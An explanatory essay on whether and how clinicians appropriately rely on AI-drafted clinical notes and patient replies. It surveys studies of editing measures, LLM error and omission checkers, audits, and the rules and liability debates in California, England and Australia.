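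Even the share of appropriate decisions can be misleading. Participants in one version of that experiment followed more of the advice than those in another, whether it was right or wrong. They made appropriate decisions about 67% of the time, compared with 62% in the other version, but caught fewer of the AI's errors (35% versus 44%). Most of the advice was right, so following more of it raised the share of appropriate decisions. The same would happen in a clinic where most drafts are good.

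### Why drafts don't fit

The hotel experiment worked because the researchers knew which reviews were fake. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, point out that most, if not all, studies of appropriate reliance assume that someone knows whether the AI's output is correct. These studies also treat each output as entirely right or entirely wrong.

If a drafted note has 29 accurate sentences and one wrong dose, a clinician who corrects the dose and signs has done what the hospital wants. An evaluator who has to count the whole draft as either accepted or rejected would wrongly conclude that the clinician relied too much on a draft with a dangerous error, or too little on the 29 accurate sentences.

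A draft can also be wrong without containing a false sentence. Dartmouth's press release describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A rule for accepting or rejecting a draft's sentences doesn't cover a question that is missing from the draft.

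Schemmer and colleagues' measure also needs the person's first answer, and a clinician who opens a draft usually hasn't written one.

Their paper also includes a test that is easier to apply to drafts. Reliance is appropriate overall if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This requires only a way to rate quality, so many different texts can score well. By this test, the Kyoto doctors relied on their drafts appropriately and the Seoul doctors did not, at least on correctness. Yet most of the Seoul doctors removed the one invented treatment, and a correction like that raises an average rating only slightly.

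One option is to set no target for reliance. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) treats reliance as a set of writing habits, each with its own effects on learning, rather than as an amount that should match the AI's accuracy. That makes sense for students, whose teachers care how they learn, but patients need the reply to be safe whatever the clinician's writing habits are.

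### How Dartmouth researchers estimated editing

One way to avoid the problem is to treat a particular clinician's reply as the right text and measure how far the draft is from it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, did this with messages from a rural American health system. They collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians from January 2020 to September 2024, and set aside about 144,000 of them for training models. They then built three test sets:

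| Messages | Number | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 300 | 196 clinicians, during their normal work |
| Real | 300 | Four nurses, for the study |
| Partly synthetic | 100 | A physician, for the study; two nurses also answered 40 |

The clinicians who wrote replies for the study were asked what they would include if they had unlimited time. The form had a separate box for each of eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and what to do if things get worse.

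The researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS and three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. For privacy, they gave the first three only the partly synthetic messages. Some prompts listed the eight themes. They also gave the small models similar past exchanges as examples, or trained them on clinicians' replies.

Another language model then compared each draft with the clinician's reply and counted three things:

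- Expected matches: sentences in the clinician's reply whose meaning is already in the draft.
- Expected additions: sentences in the clinician's reply that the draft lacks.
- Expected deletions: sentences left in the draft after removing the matching text.

These counts produce three scores:

Precision = matches ÷ (matches + deletions)

Recall = matches ÷ (matches + additions)

Edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

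Precision is roughly the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. Edit-F1 combines them and is high only if both are high.

Suppose a patient feels sick after starting a new drug. The clinician would send four sentences: some sympathy, a question about when the nausea comes on, a question about pregnancy, and an instruction to call if she can't keep fluids down. The draft has six sentences, with the same sympathy and instruction plus four about diet. That makes two matches, two additions and four deletions. Precision is 2/6 (0.33), recall is 2/4 (0.50), and edit-F1 is 0.40.

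The judging model seems to match sentences reliably. It agreed with human annotators on 96% of the decisions in a test of 50 examples. But the score weights every sentence equally, so if the draft had included the sympathy and the question about timing but left out the instruction to call, it would still have scored 0.40.

The best drafts scored about as well as a reply from another clinician:

| What served as the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
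|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with themes in the prompt | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The best small model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on clinicians' replies and then on the themes, scored 0.25. Gemini's score comes from the partly synthetic messages, and results on real messages were worse. No method raised the small models' average above 0.15 on either set of real messages.

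The drafts also differed in content from clinicians' replies. With only a basic prompt, 2% of the small models' drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of those drafts and 34% of clinicians' replies. Listing the themes in the prompt raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%, so part of this problem is easy to fix.

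### One clinician's reply as another's draft

The 0.24 comes from the 40 messages that the physician and both nurses answered. Seegmiller and colleagues treated each person's reply as a draft for each of the others, which gave six pairings per message and 240 comparisons in total.

One of the messages came from a patient whose allergy medication wasn't helping enough. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medications the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked six questions, including whether the patient had a fever or shortness of breath, then told the patient to make an appointment and to call the triage nurses if the symptoms got worse. Neither reply looks wrong, but each would be a poor draft for the clinician who wrote the other.

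The clinicians agreed more about which topics to cover. When the researchers compared only the themes of the sentences, the clinicians' replies scored 0.62 against one another, and Gemini's drafts scored 0.64 against the clinicians'. But the clinicians still disagreed about some topics that affect safety. For 53% of the 40 messages, at least one clinician included a backup plan and at least one did not. Some clinicians told the researchers that the benefit of these plans doesn't justify the burden on patients.

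Because clinicians disagree, a draft's similarity to any one clinician's reply is limited evidence of its quality. A draft that scores 0.25 for overlap with that reply might be as good as a colleague's reply or much worse. A better model won't necessarily score much higher, because even an excellent reply can differ from the one a particular nurse wrote.

But the 0.24 isn't a strict ceiling, since Gemini scored slightly higher. Its drafts covered more of what the clinician wanted but also contained more to delete. A model could also learn one clinician's habits, as Seegmiller and colleagues recommend. That would probably reduce editing, but the model might also learn to leave out whatever that clinician tends to forget.

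Three people and 40 messages are a small sample for estimating how much clinicians disagree in general. Some of the disagreement may also reflect the difference between a physician's job and a nurse's. More importantly, the researchers report how much the replies overlapped but not whether each clinician would have been willing to send the others' replies, and nearly all of them might have been acceptable.

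### Estimated edits and editing time

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the best scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in clinicians' edits. This reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and then typing the whole reply, not to writing from scratch. In the nausea example, deleting and retyping would take ten edits, while fixing the draft takes six (two additions and four deletions), so the edit-F1 of 0.40 corresponds to a 40% saving. Writing the reply on a blank screen takes four additions, two fewer edits than fixing the draft.

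The nausea draft saves the clinician from writing two sentences but requires four deletions, so it is faster than a blank screen only if deleting a sentence takes less than half as long as writing one. At Gemini's precision of 0.20, there are four deletions for each match, so deleting a sentence has to take less than a quarter as long as writing one. That seems achievable, since a clinician can delete a whole paragraph at once. But the clinician also has to read the draft to know what to delete, and in the Dutch study of live drafts, reading used up most of the time saved.

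The Dartmouth study can't show whether editing a draft takes longer than writing a reply, because the researchers estimated the edits and didn't time anyone. The health system didn't allow these models to draft replies to live messages, so no clinician in the study edited a draft for a waiting patient. Some press coverage went further than the evidence. ICT&Health's *When AI creates more work than it saves* (2026) reports that correcting AI text often takes doctors more time than writing it themselves. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports that a study of 146,000 messages found that drafts often create more editing work than they save. Most of those messages were training data, and the scores come from 700.

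Dartmouth's press release encouraged this reading by reporting that physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them, although it left measuring that time to future work. Patient Care Online (2026) did mention that the time had yet to be measured. In the release, Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft has a substantial benefit only if the clinician edits less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% may take more effort than starting again. These guesses are reasonable, but the study didn't test them.

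### Two clinicians with 100 drafts each

The clinician who edits more can even be less safe. In an invented example, two clinicians each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error, and neither introduces new errors.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 60 | 12 |
| Serious errors fixed | 2 | 9 |
| Serious errors sent | 8 | 1 |

B left most of the wording alone and found nearly all the serious errors, but a manager who saw only the edit rates would think that A was the careful one. If A had picked 60 drafts at random, about six would have contained a serious error, so A either chose the wrong drafts or rewrote sentences around errors without noticing them.

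Appropriate reliance doesn't seem to have an established definition for clinical drafts. The measures researchers already use imply one candidate, and the others are the author's own. The risk-based definition adapts an idea from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023).

| Reliance is appropriate if | Origin |
|---|---|
| The final text is close to what the clinician would have written alone | Implied by edit-F1 and similar measures |
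| The final text contains no consequential error | Author's own, based on the standard definition |
| The clinician's checking is in proportion to the risk | Author's own, adapted from Fok and Weld |
| The clinician's edits score highly when weighted by clinical severity | Author's own |

### Similarity to the clinician's own text

Similarity is a popular measure because a computer can calculate it easily. Guo and colleagues found that researchers commonly compare drafted replies with clinicians' replies by length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. For essays, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) measures reliance as the share of characters in the final text that came from the AI.

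By these measures, A would probably appear to rely on the drafts less than B. A's final texts contain less of the AI's wording and are probably closer to A's usual style, but they also contain eight serious errors. Using similarity as a measure also means assuming that the clinician's own text would have been right, but clinicians' own notes and replies often leave things out too.

Once clinicians have seen a draft, it is also hard to know what they would have written without it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion wrote text more like it, even when they didn't copy it word for word. The paper distinguishes between adopting an AI's output, which can be measured by similarity, and relying on it too much, which can be identified only by judging whether adopting it was a good idea. Similarity can help a vendor predict how much of a draft clinicians will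 want to change, but it can't show whether their changes were right.

### No consequential error in the final text

If the test is whether a consequential error remains, A passes on 92 texts and B on 99. This test is close to what patients need, and it doesn't penalize harmless differences in wording. It also covers omissions if whoever checks the final text looks for them.

The weakness is that a clinician can pass by luck. If A had sent all 100 drafts without reading any, 90 would have passed, only two fewer than A's score of 92. At the 5.3% rate of seriously harmful errors that physicians reported at UC Davis, a clinician who signed ten notes unread would have about a 58% chance of signing no such error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly notes that users of an accurate system can get good results by accepting everything, which it calls compliance rather than appropriate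 reliance.

A better measure is therefore the share of draft errors that clinicians catch, which is 20% for A and 90% for B. To calculate it, someone has to find the errors independently and decide in advance which ones are consequential, because changing the review standard can more than triple the share of notes counted as having an error.

Fok and Weld have a more basic objection to judging reliance by results. Suppose two patients write the same message about a mild headache, their charts look the same, and the clinician sends both the same reassuring draft. One turns out to have a brain bleed. If reliance is judged by outcome, the clinician relied on the draft appropriately for one patient and inappropriately for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Reviewers can avoid this by judging the text on what the clinician knew, or should have found out, at the time.

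### Checking in proportion to risk

Fok and Weld prefer to judge the person's strategy. They consider reliance appropriate if people accept an AI's recommendation when they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for an unsure person to follow the AI, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

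For a draft, the clinician's main decision is how carefully to check each part. A check is worth making if:

chance of an error × chance of finding it × harm if it remains > cost of checking

Suppose the dose is wrong in 2% of a scribe's drafts and the family history in 4%, but a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm on average. If both checks take the same time and are equally likely to catch an error when there is one, checking the dose prevents ten times as much harm. A clinician who is short of time should therefore check the dose first, even though the family history is wrong more often. For a reply that confirms an appointment, a glance at the date may be enough. When a chemotherapy patient reports a fever, the clinician should decide how urgent it is before reading the draft, because most of the harmful drafts in the Mass General Brigham experiment got the urgency wrong.

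This definition treats signing without reading as a failure even when the draft turns out to be fine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a common definition of overreliance that is consistent with this, covering both accepting wrong output and delegating a task to a system when that is undesirable. Under the definition used here, a careful clinician who misses something that a reasonable check wouldn't have found has not failed.

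However, the clinician needs a decent estimate of the risk, and a new version of the model may make different errors from the old one. Knowing that the drafts are usually good isn't enough because, as Fok and Weld point out, someone who decides based only on past performance can't do better than the AI alone. If a clinician signs every draft because most are fine, the signed notes will contain the same errors as the drafts.

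Omissions are also hard to catch with this strategy. Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that reports whether there is a path through a maze. If the AI draws a valid path, a person can quickly confirm that one exists, but an invalid path doesn't prove that no valid path exists. Similarly, links from a note to the transcript can help a clinician confirm that the patient mentioned an aspirin allergy, but they can't show that the note includes everything important the patient said.

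It is also hard to observe how much effort clinicians put into checking a draft. A log can record that a note was open for 40 seconds, but not whether the clinician was reading the dose or answering the phone.

### Edits weighted by severity

Severity weights are meant to give a corrected dose more credit than a changed comma. Suppose each edited draft contains one edit, and a serious correction earns ten points while any other edit earns one. A, with 2 serious corrections and 58 other edits, gets 78 points, and B, with 9 and 3, gets 93. If a serious correction earns five points instead, A scores higher, 68 to 48. B scores higher only if a serious correction is worth at least eight minor ones.

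Giving no points for style changes would help, but someone would have to sort the edits by purpose, which software can't yet do reliably. A clinician could also earn more points by receiving worse drafts. If a vendor halved the number of errors in its drafts, B's score would fall even if B checked just as well as before.

The score needs to include the errors that the clinician missed. Dividing the total severity of the corrected errors by the total severity of all the errors in the drafts gives A 20% and B 90%, if the ten errors are equally serious. Counting the share of serious errors caught gives the same result. Weights become useful when errors differ in severity, because they prevent several corrected dates from making up for a missed overdose. But someone has to find the missed errors before they can be weighted.

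### Combining the definitions

The most defensible definition is probably that a clinician relies on drafts appropriately if they check each one in proportion to its risk and, over many drafts, catch most of the consequential errors. It is fairer to judge a single decision by how the clinician checked the draft, since a good check sometimes misses an error. The results over many drafts show whether that way of checking works, and weighting errors by severity can help to summarize them.

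Reviewers would still disagree about some texts, but they may disagree less if they are asked whether a competent clinician could reasonably have sent the reply, instead of whether they would have written it themselves. Hu and colleagues report that researchers often use a similar test, judging a draft's usefulness by whether clinicians think they could send it directly. Both replies to the Dartmouth allergy patient might pass, although they share little text. If reviewers were split on whether the shorter reply should have asked about shortness of breath, the clinic would need to agree on a standard before it could fairly blame anyone for leaving the question out.

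## How do health systems and regulators check that drafts are reviewed?

To learn whether its clinicians catch errors in drafts, a hospital has to find those errors independently, which is slow and usually requires a recording. It is easier to run checks on every note, such as how much text changed or how long the note was open, but these don't measure whether errors were caught. Official rules require clinicians to review drafts but don't define an adequate review, so each hospital has to choose its own checks.

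### Edit counts and alerts

Vendors' edit statistics can cover every note at almost no cost. Health systems can use them to identify clinicians who have stopped editing, such as the four at UC Irvine who changed no medical terms in any section, or specialties whose doctors rewrite everything. UC Davis planned to track both unedited and heavily edited notes. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) argues that a practice should treat a physician who stops editing as a warning sign, not a productivity gain.

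Edit statistics don't show whether the unedited notes were right, and they often come from the company that sells the scribe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says hospitals should collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

A hospital could also set up an alert for notes that a clinician signs without editing or within a few seconds of opening. The 1,000-word notes in the Hawaiian pilot take about four minutes to read, so a doctor who signs one after 20 seconds hasn't read it all. But a doctor can leave a note open without reading it, and one who knows about the alert for unedited notes could avoid it by adding a comma.

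Most of these alerts would be for good drafts. At the UC Davis rate, unedited notes would have set off about 1,120 alerts in the two-month pilot, perhaps 60 of them for seriously wrong drafts. Using the alerts to choose notes for an audit would probably make more sense than interrupting doctors with them.

### Audits, recordings and patients

In an audit, another clinician reads a sample of signed notes or sent replies. The auditor may notice errors that an edit count can't show, such as an implausible dose or a plan that doesn't fit the diagnosis. But an auditor who has only the signed note can't tell that an aspirin allergy is missing or that nobody examined the patient's abdomen.

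Audits of individual doctors also need large samples. Suppose a doctor signs every draft unread, and 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error. If an auditor checks 20 of that doctor's notes, there is about a one in three chance that none of them contains a serious error.

Auditors can find many more errors when they have the recording, but it may soon be deleted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organization to delete the audio and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England also suggests telling patients that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate".

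Deleting the recordings protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the best evidence of how well the clinician checked the draft. The exception for monitoring seems to allow a hospital to keep a random sample of recordings for a few weeks, though the hospital would then have to change what it tells patients.

Auditors who compare notes with recordings also have to decide which differences matter. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An audit that counted every difference would therefore fail even careful doctors.

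Patients can catch some errors that an auditor can't, because they know which knee hurts and which drugs they actually take. In England, patients have a legal right to ask for inaccurate or incomplete data about them to be corrected. A Medical Xpress article (2024) suggests that patients who know about a scribe may be more motivated to read their records.

Many patients won't read the note, and those who do may not recognize a wrong dose or a missing test. A patient who receives bad advice in a portal reply may simply follow it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of the number of errors. Each complaint is still worth tracing, and a hospital that has kept the AI draft can see whether the doctor missed the error or introduced it.

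### An automated checker for Stanford's drafted replies

A language model can check every draft, which no team of auditors could do. The Stanford study in which a physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafted replies mainly tested such a checker.

Chen and colleagues first made a list of possible errors. Physicians and researchers wrote an initial version, OpenAI's o3-mini applied it to 1,000 messages and proposed 13 additions, and a physician then revised it. The revised list had 59 specific errors in five categories: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility.

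The basic checker receives the patient's message, the draft and the chart information available when the model wrote the draft. It decides whether the draft contains an error and, if so, chooses labels from the list.

The enhanced checker also receives up to five similar past patient messages, along with the clinicians' replies. Software filters the archive by physician, department and specialty, then ranks the remaining messages by how close they are in meaning to the new one. These examples can show the checker how a clinic usually handles a request, but it isn't instructed to imitate them or compare the draft with them directly. A physician reviewed the examples for 56 messages and found them helpful for 86%.

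Chen and colleagues ran both versions on 1,570 messages, chosen at random within each specialty. For the comparison with a physician, they used 100 of these messages, half of which the automated system had flagged for an error. The paper doesn't explain why neither version flagged exactly 50 of the 100. Perhaps a message counted as flagged if either version had found an error.

| Drafts with at least one error | Basic checker | Enhanced checker | Physician |
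|---|---|---|---|
| Any category | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Communication quality and readability | 37 | 32 | 16 |
| Privacy and security | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Bias and stigmatization | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Accessibility | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The checkers flagged too few clinical problems and too many problems with wording. They often missed breaches of a clinic's usual workflow, which staff may never have written down. They also flagged instructions as ambiguous when the physician thought they were clear.

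The past replies improved the checker's agreement with the physician. The enhanced checker assigned exactly the same specific error labels as the physician to 50 of the 100 drafts, compared with 33 for the basic checker. On the five broad categories, the enhanced checker matched the physician for 56 drafts and the basic checker for 45.

These agreement figures are less impressive than they look because the physician found no errors in 43 drafts. A checker that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physician on all 43, which is more drafts than the basic checker matched for specific errors.

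Counting the errors themselves is more informative. The physician assigned 102 error labels. The basic checker found 30 of them and added 102 that the physician hadn't assigned, while the enhanced checker found 59 and added 75. By this physician's standard, more than half of the enhanced checker's labels were false alarms. Another physician might have accepted some of them, since clinicians often disagree about the quality of drafts.

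Using the enhanced checker, Chen and colleagues also found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they had ignored. This is some of the best evidence that clinicians are selective about which drafts they use, though it depends on an imperfect checker.

A few serious omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians miss subtle clinical errors. That may be true, but the differences were at most about one percentage point, which could come from one or two drafts. The check also covered only the drafts, not the replies clinicians sent, so it can't show whether clinicians corrected the errors.

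### Telling a flawed note from a correct one

A checker that flags nearly everything will catch most errors and look competent on some common accuracy scores. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested LLMs for this with pairs of notes that differ by one sentence. In one pair, the notes name different bacteria as the cause of an infection, and only one is right. The models saw each note separately and had to flag the flawed one and clear the correct one.

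Random guessing would get both notes right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 open-weight models (which a hospital can download and run itself) averaged less than that, and the best scored 28.0%.

A model that labels nearly every note the same way can do worse than guessing. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the flawed notes, but it also flagged 93% of the correct ones and labeled both notes correctly in only 4.6% of pairs. It still had one of the three highest F1 scores, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, on one English test set. A hospital that chose a checker by F1 score could therefore choose one of the worst models.

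On the same English test set, even when a model flagged both the flawed note and the correct note in a pair, it had usually cited the false sentence as evidence in the flawed one. Zhang and Beheshti suggest that such models could pick out passages for a clinician to check, if the number of false alarms stays manageable.

The results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do, because most of the 15 models were small and none was close to today's best. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model from August 2025, got 42.3% of pairs right on the English test set, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model. The models also had to recognize medical mistakes from the note alone, without a transcript. The test is still useful to a hospital choosing a checker, because it shows whether a high detection rate comes from recognizing errors or from flagging everything.

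### Finding what a note leaves out

Every error in those pairs was a substitution, so the test did not cover omissions. In their companion study to the three-scribe audit, Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges could barely tell a note with an omission from its complete version. The judges did even worse when they had no complete version for comparison, which is the situation a hospital faces. The judge design that had done best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

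Asking the judges to look for missing information made them flag more notes, complete and incomplete alike. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict then flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

One of the judges is a product that Composo, the lead author's company, uses in its own evaluations. The judge's instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, but telling the judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 16.4% to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes, so the higher detection rate didn't add false alarms in this case. The result is more credible because the company had little to gain from publishing it.

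The two methods that start by listing the transcript's facts did better. One does everything in a single long prompt, and the other uses a separate step for each task. The table below applies their detection rates to 1,000 notes, assuming 154 have an omission, the same rate as in the three-scribe audit.

| | Omissions flagged | Omissions missed | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 57 | 97 | 52 |
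| Separate steps | 38 | 116 | 23 |

The single prompt catches more than the version with separate steps, but almost half of its flags are false alarms. The separate-steps version shows which fact is missing, so a clinician can settle each flag in seconds. These numbers are optimistic for a hospital, because the cutoffs Fox and colleagues set on their test notes didn't carry over to the commercial scribes' notes. A hospital would have to recalibrate the checker on its own notes.

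More computing power would probably help. Fox and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning for most of the judges, to match the cost and speed of checkers in everyday use. When they turned reasoning on for the single-prompt judge, its score on pairs with an omission rose from 0.55 to 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5.

Human reviewers may not be much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in drafted replies, whether omissions or false statements. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the judges' 37%. But an automated checker doesn't have to be very good to be worth adding, as long as clinicians don't treat the absence of a flag as proof that the note is complete.

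### What the rules require

California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, applies directly to drafted replies. It requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information to include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for contacting a person. The California Legislature (2024) exempted any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The law was still in force in August 2026, when the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed it among existing laws.

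The law doesn't define "read and reviewed", so a doctor who glances at a draft for five seconds could claim the same exemption as one who checks it against the chart. It does specify who must review the draft, so a reply about a patient's test results that only an unlicensed scheduler has read still needs the notice. The exemption also weakens checking by patients, because those who don't know that AI drafted a reply have less reason to question it.

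Australia's main national advice on reviewing drafted notes is the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025). It advises clinicians to review every draft for accuracy and quality, ideally as soon as the visit ends, when they presumably remember it best. They should look for hallucinations, missing information, too much summarizing, and bias related to the patient's characteristics.

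The Commission also wants clinicians to label notes that AI helped write, report near misses as well as adverse events, and tell their organization and the developer about any decline in quality. This advice is more practical than most official guidance but doesn't include a way to measure whether a review was good enough.

England's rules on review come from two NHS England documents. One is the information governance guidance, which Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported as new in April. It requires clinicians to check the notes every time they use a scribe and correct any inaccuracies before the text enters the record. They must do this "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", which could mean soon enough to remember the visit, with enough time to read the note, or both. NHS England also says that if the scribe has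 translated a conversation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation.

NHS England also says that organizations should make sure clinicians check drafts thoroughly, through policies, training and audits where needed. The adoption guidance calls for ongoing audits of clinical documentation and reviews of incident reports, but it doesn't specify how many notes to audit or how many errors are acceptable.

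In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on healthcare AI in general. It recommends that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools, train staff and report safety events confidentially, but it doesn't set a standard for reviewing drafted notes or replies.

None of these rules sets a minimum reading time or detection rate for reviewers. A fixed reading time would be too long for a two-line reply and too short for a complicated note. Regulators could instead require hospitals to measure how many of the consequential errors in a sample of drafts remain after review. Hospitals could still decide how to review drafts, but they would need to keep some recordings.

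### Who should be responsible for a missed error?

Official guidance in Australia and England makes clinicians responsible for the accuracy of notes they draft with an AI scribe. Critics object that this puts the risk on clinicians without giving them time to manage it. One of them, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, says in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that review now takes up the time that scribes save, and that employers who expect greater efficiency may give doctors more work and less protected time for checking. She wants clinicians and vendors to share accountability.

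In the study of five academic centers, access to a scribe was associated with a saving of about one minute per half-hour visit, so one extra minute of checking per note would use up the whole saving. If a hospital fills the saved time with more patients, clinicians have none of it left for more careful review. Bala advises protecting the saved time and not trying to "spend it twice".

The usual reply is that only the clinician knows what happened in the visit. Andrews herself gives examples that support this. When one of her patients said, "I guess I could try to eat more meat for protein", the scribe recorded that the patient was vegetarian, which Andrews knew at once was wrong. She also notices body language and hesitation that a scribe leaves out. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners similarly points out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes* that visits depend on unspoken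 information, including nonverbal cues and test results.

This is a good reason to have the clinician review the draft, but it doesn't mean the clinician should carry all the risk. Many errors can be found without any memory of the visit. Someone with the transcript could see that the patient never said she was vegetarian, and software could compare a dose with the recording. A vendor could prevent some errors, for example by leaving the physical examination section out of notes on telephone calls.

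Lawmakers have begun to debate how to divide responsibility between AI developers and health workers. AB 2575, a California bill sponsored by a nurses' union and a labor federation, would have stopped developers from avoiding liability by arguing that a health worker failed to override the system, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The union, National Nurses United (2026), argued that companies shouldn't be able to scapegoat the worker who used the tool.

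Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. He objected that its protections against retaliation for workers would have made the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). He didn't mention the liability provision in his veto message.

On the same day, Newsom announced that he had signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use clinical decision support. Giving clinicians time to review drafts could be one such step, but it is unclear whether the law covers an AI scribe that only summarizes a visit.

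In England, the clinician is responsible for the note, but NHS England warns that liability for a negligence claim can fall on the hospital trust or primary care provider, particularly if nobody else is clearly liable or the supplier has too little cover. It advises organizations to set out the supplier's responsibilities in the contract. Sharing liability seems fairer than leaving it all with the clinician who signs, because the organization chooses the scribe and decides how many patients each clinician sees in a day.
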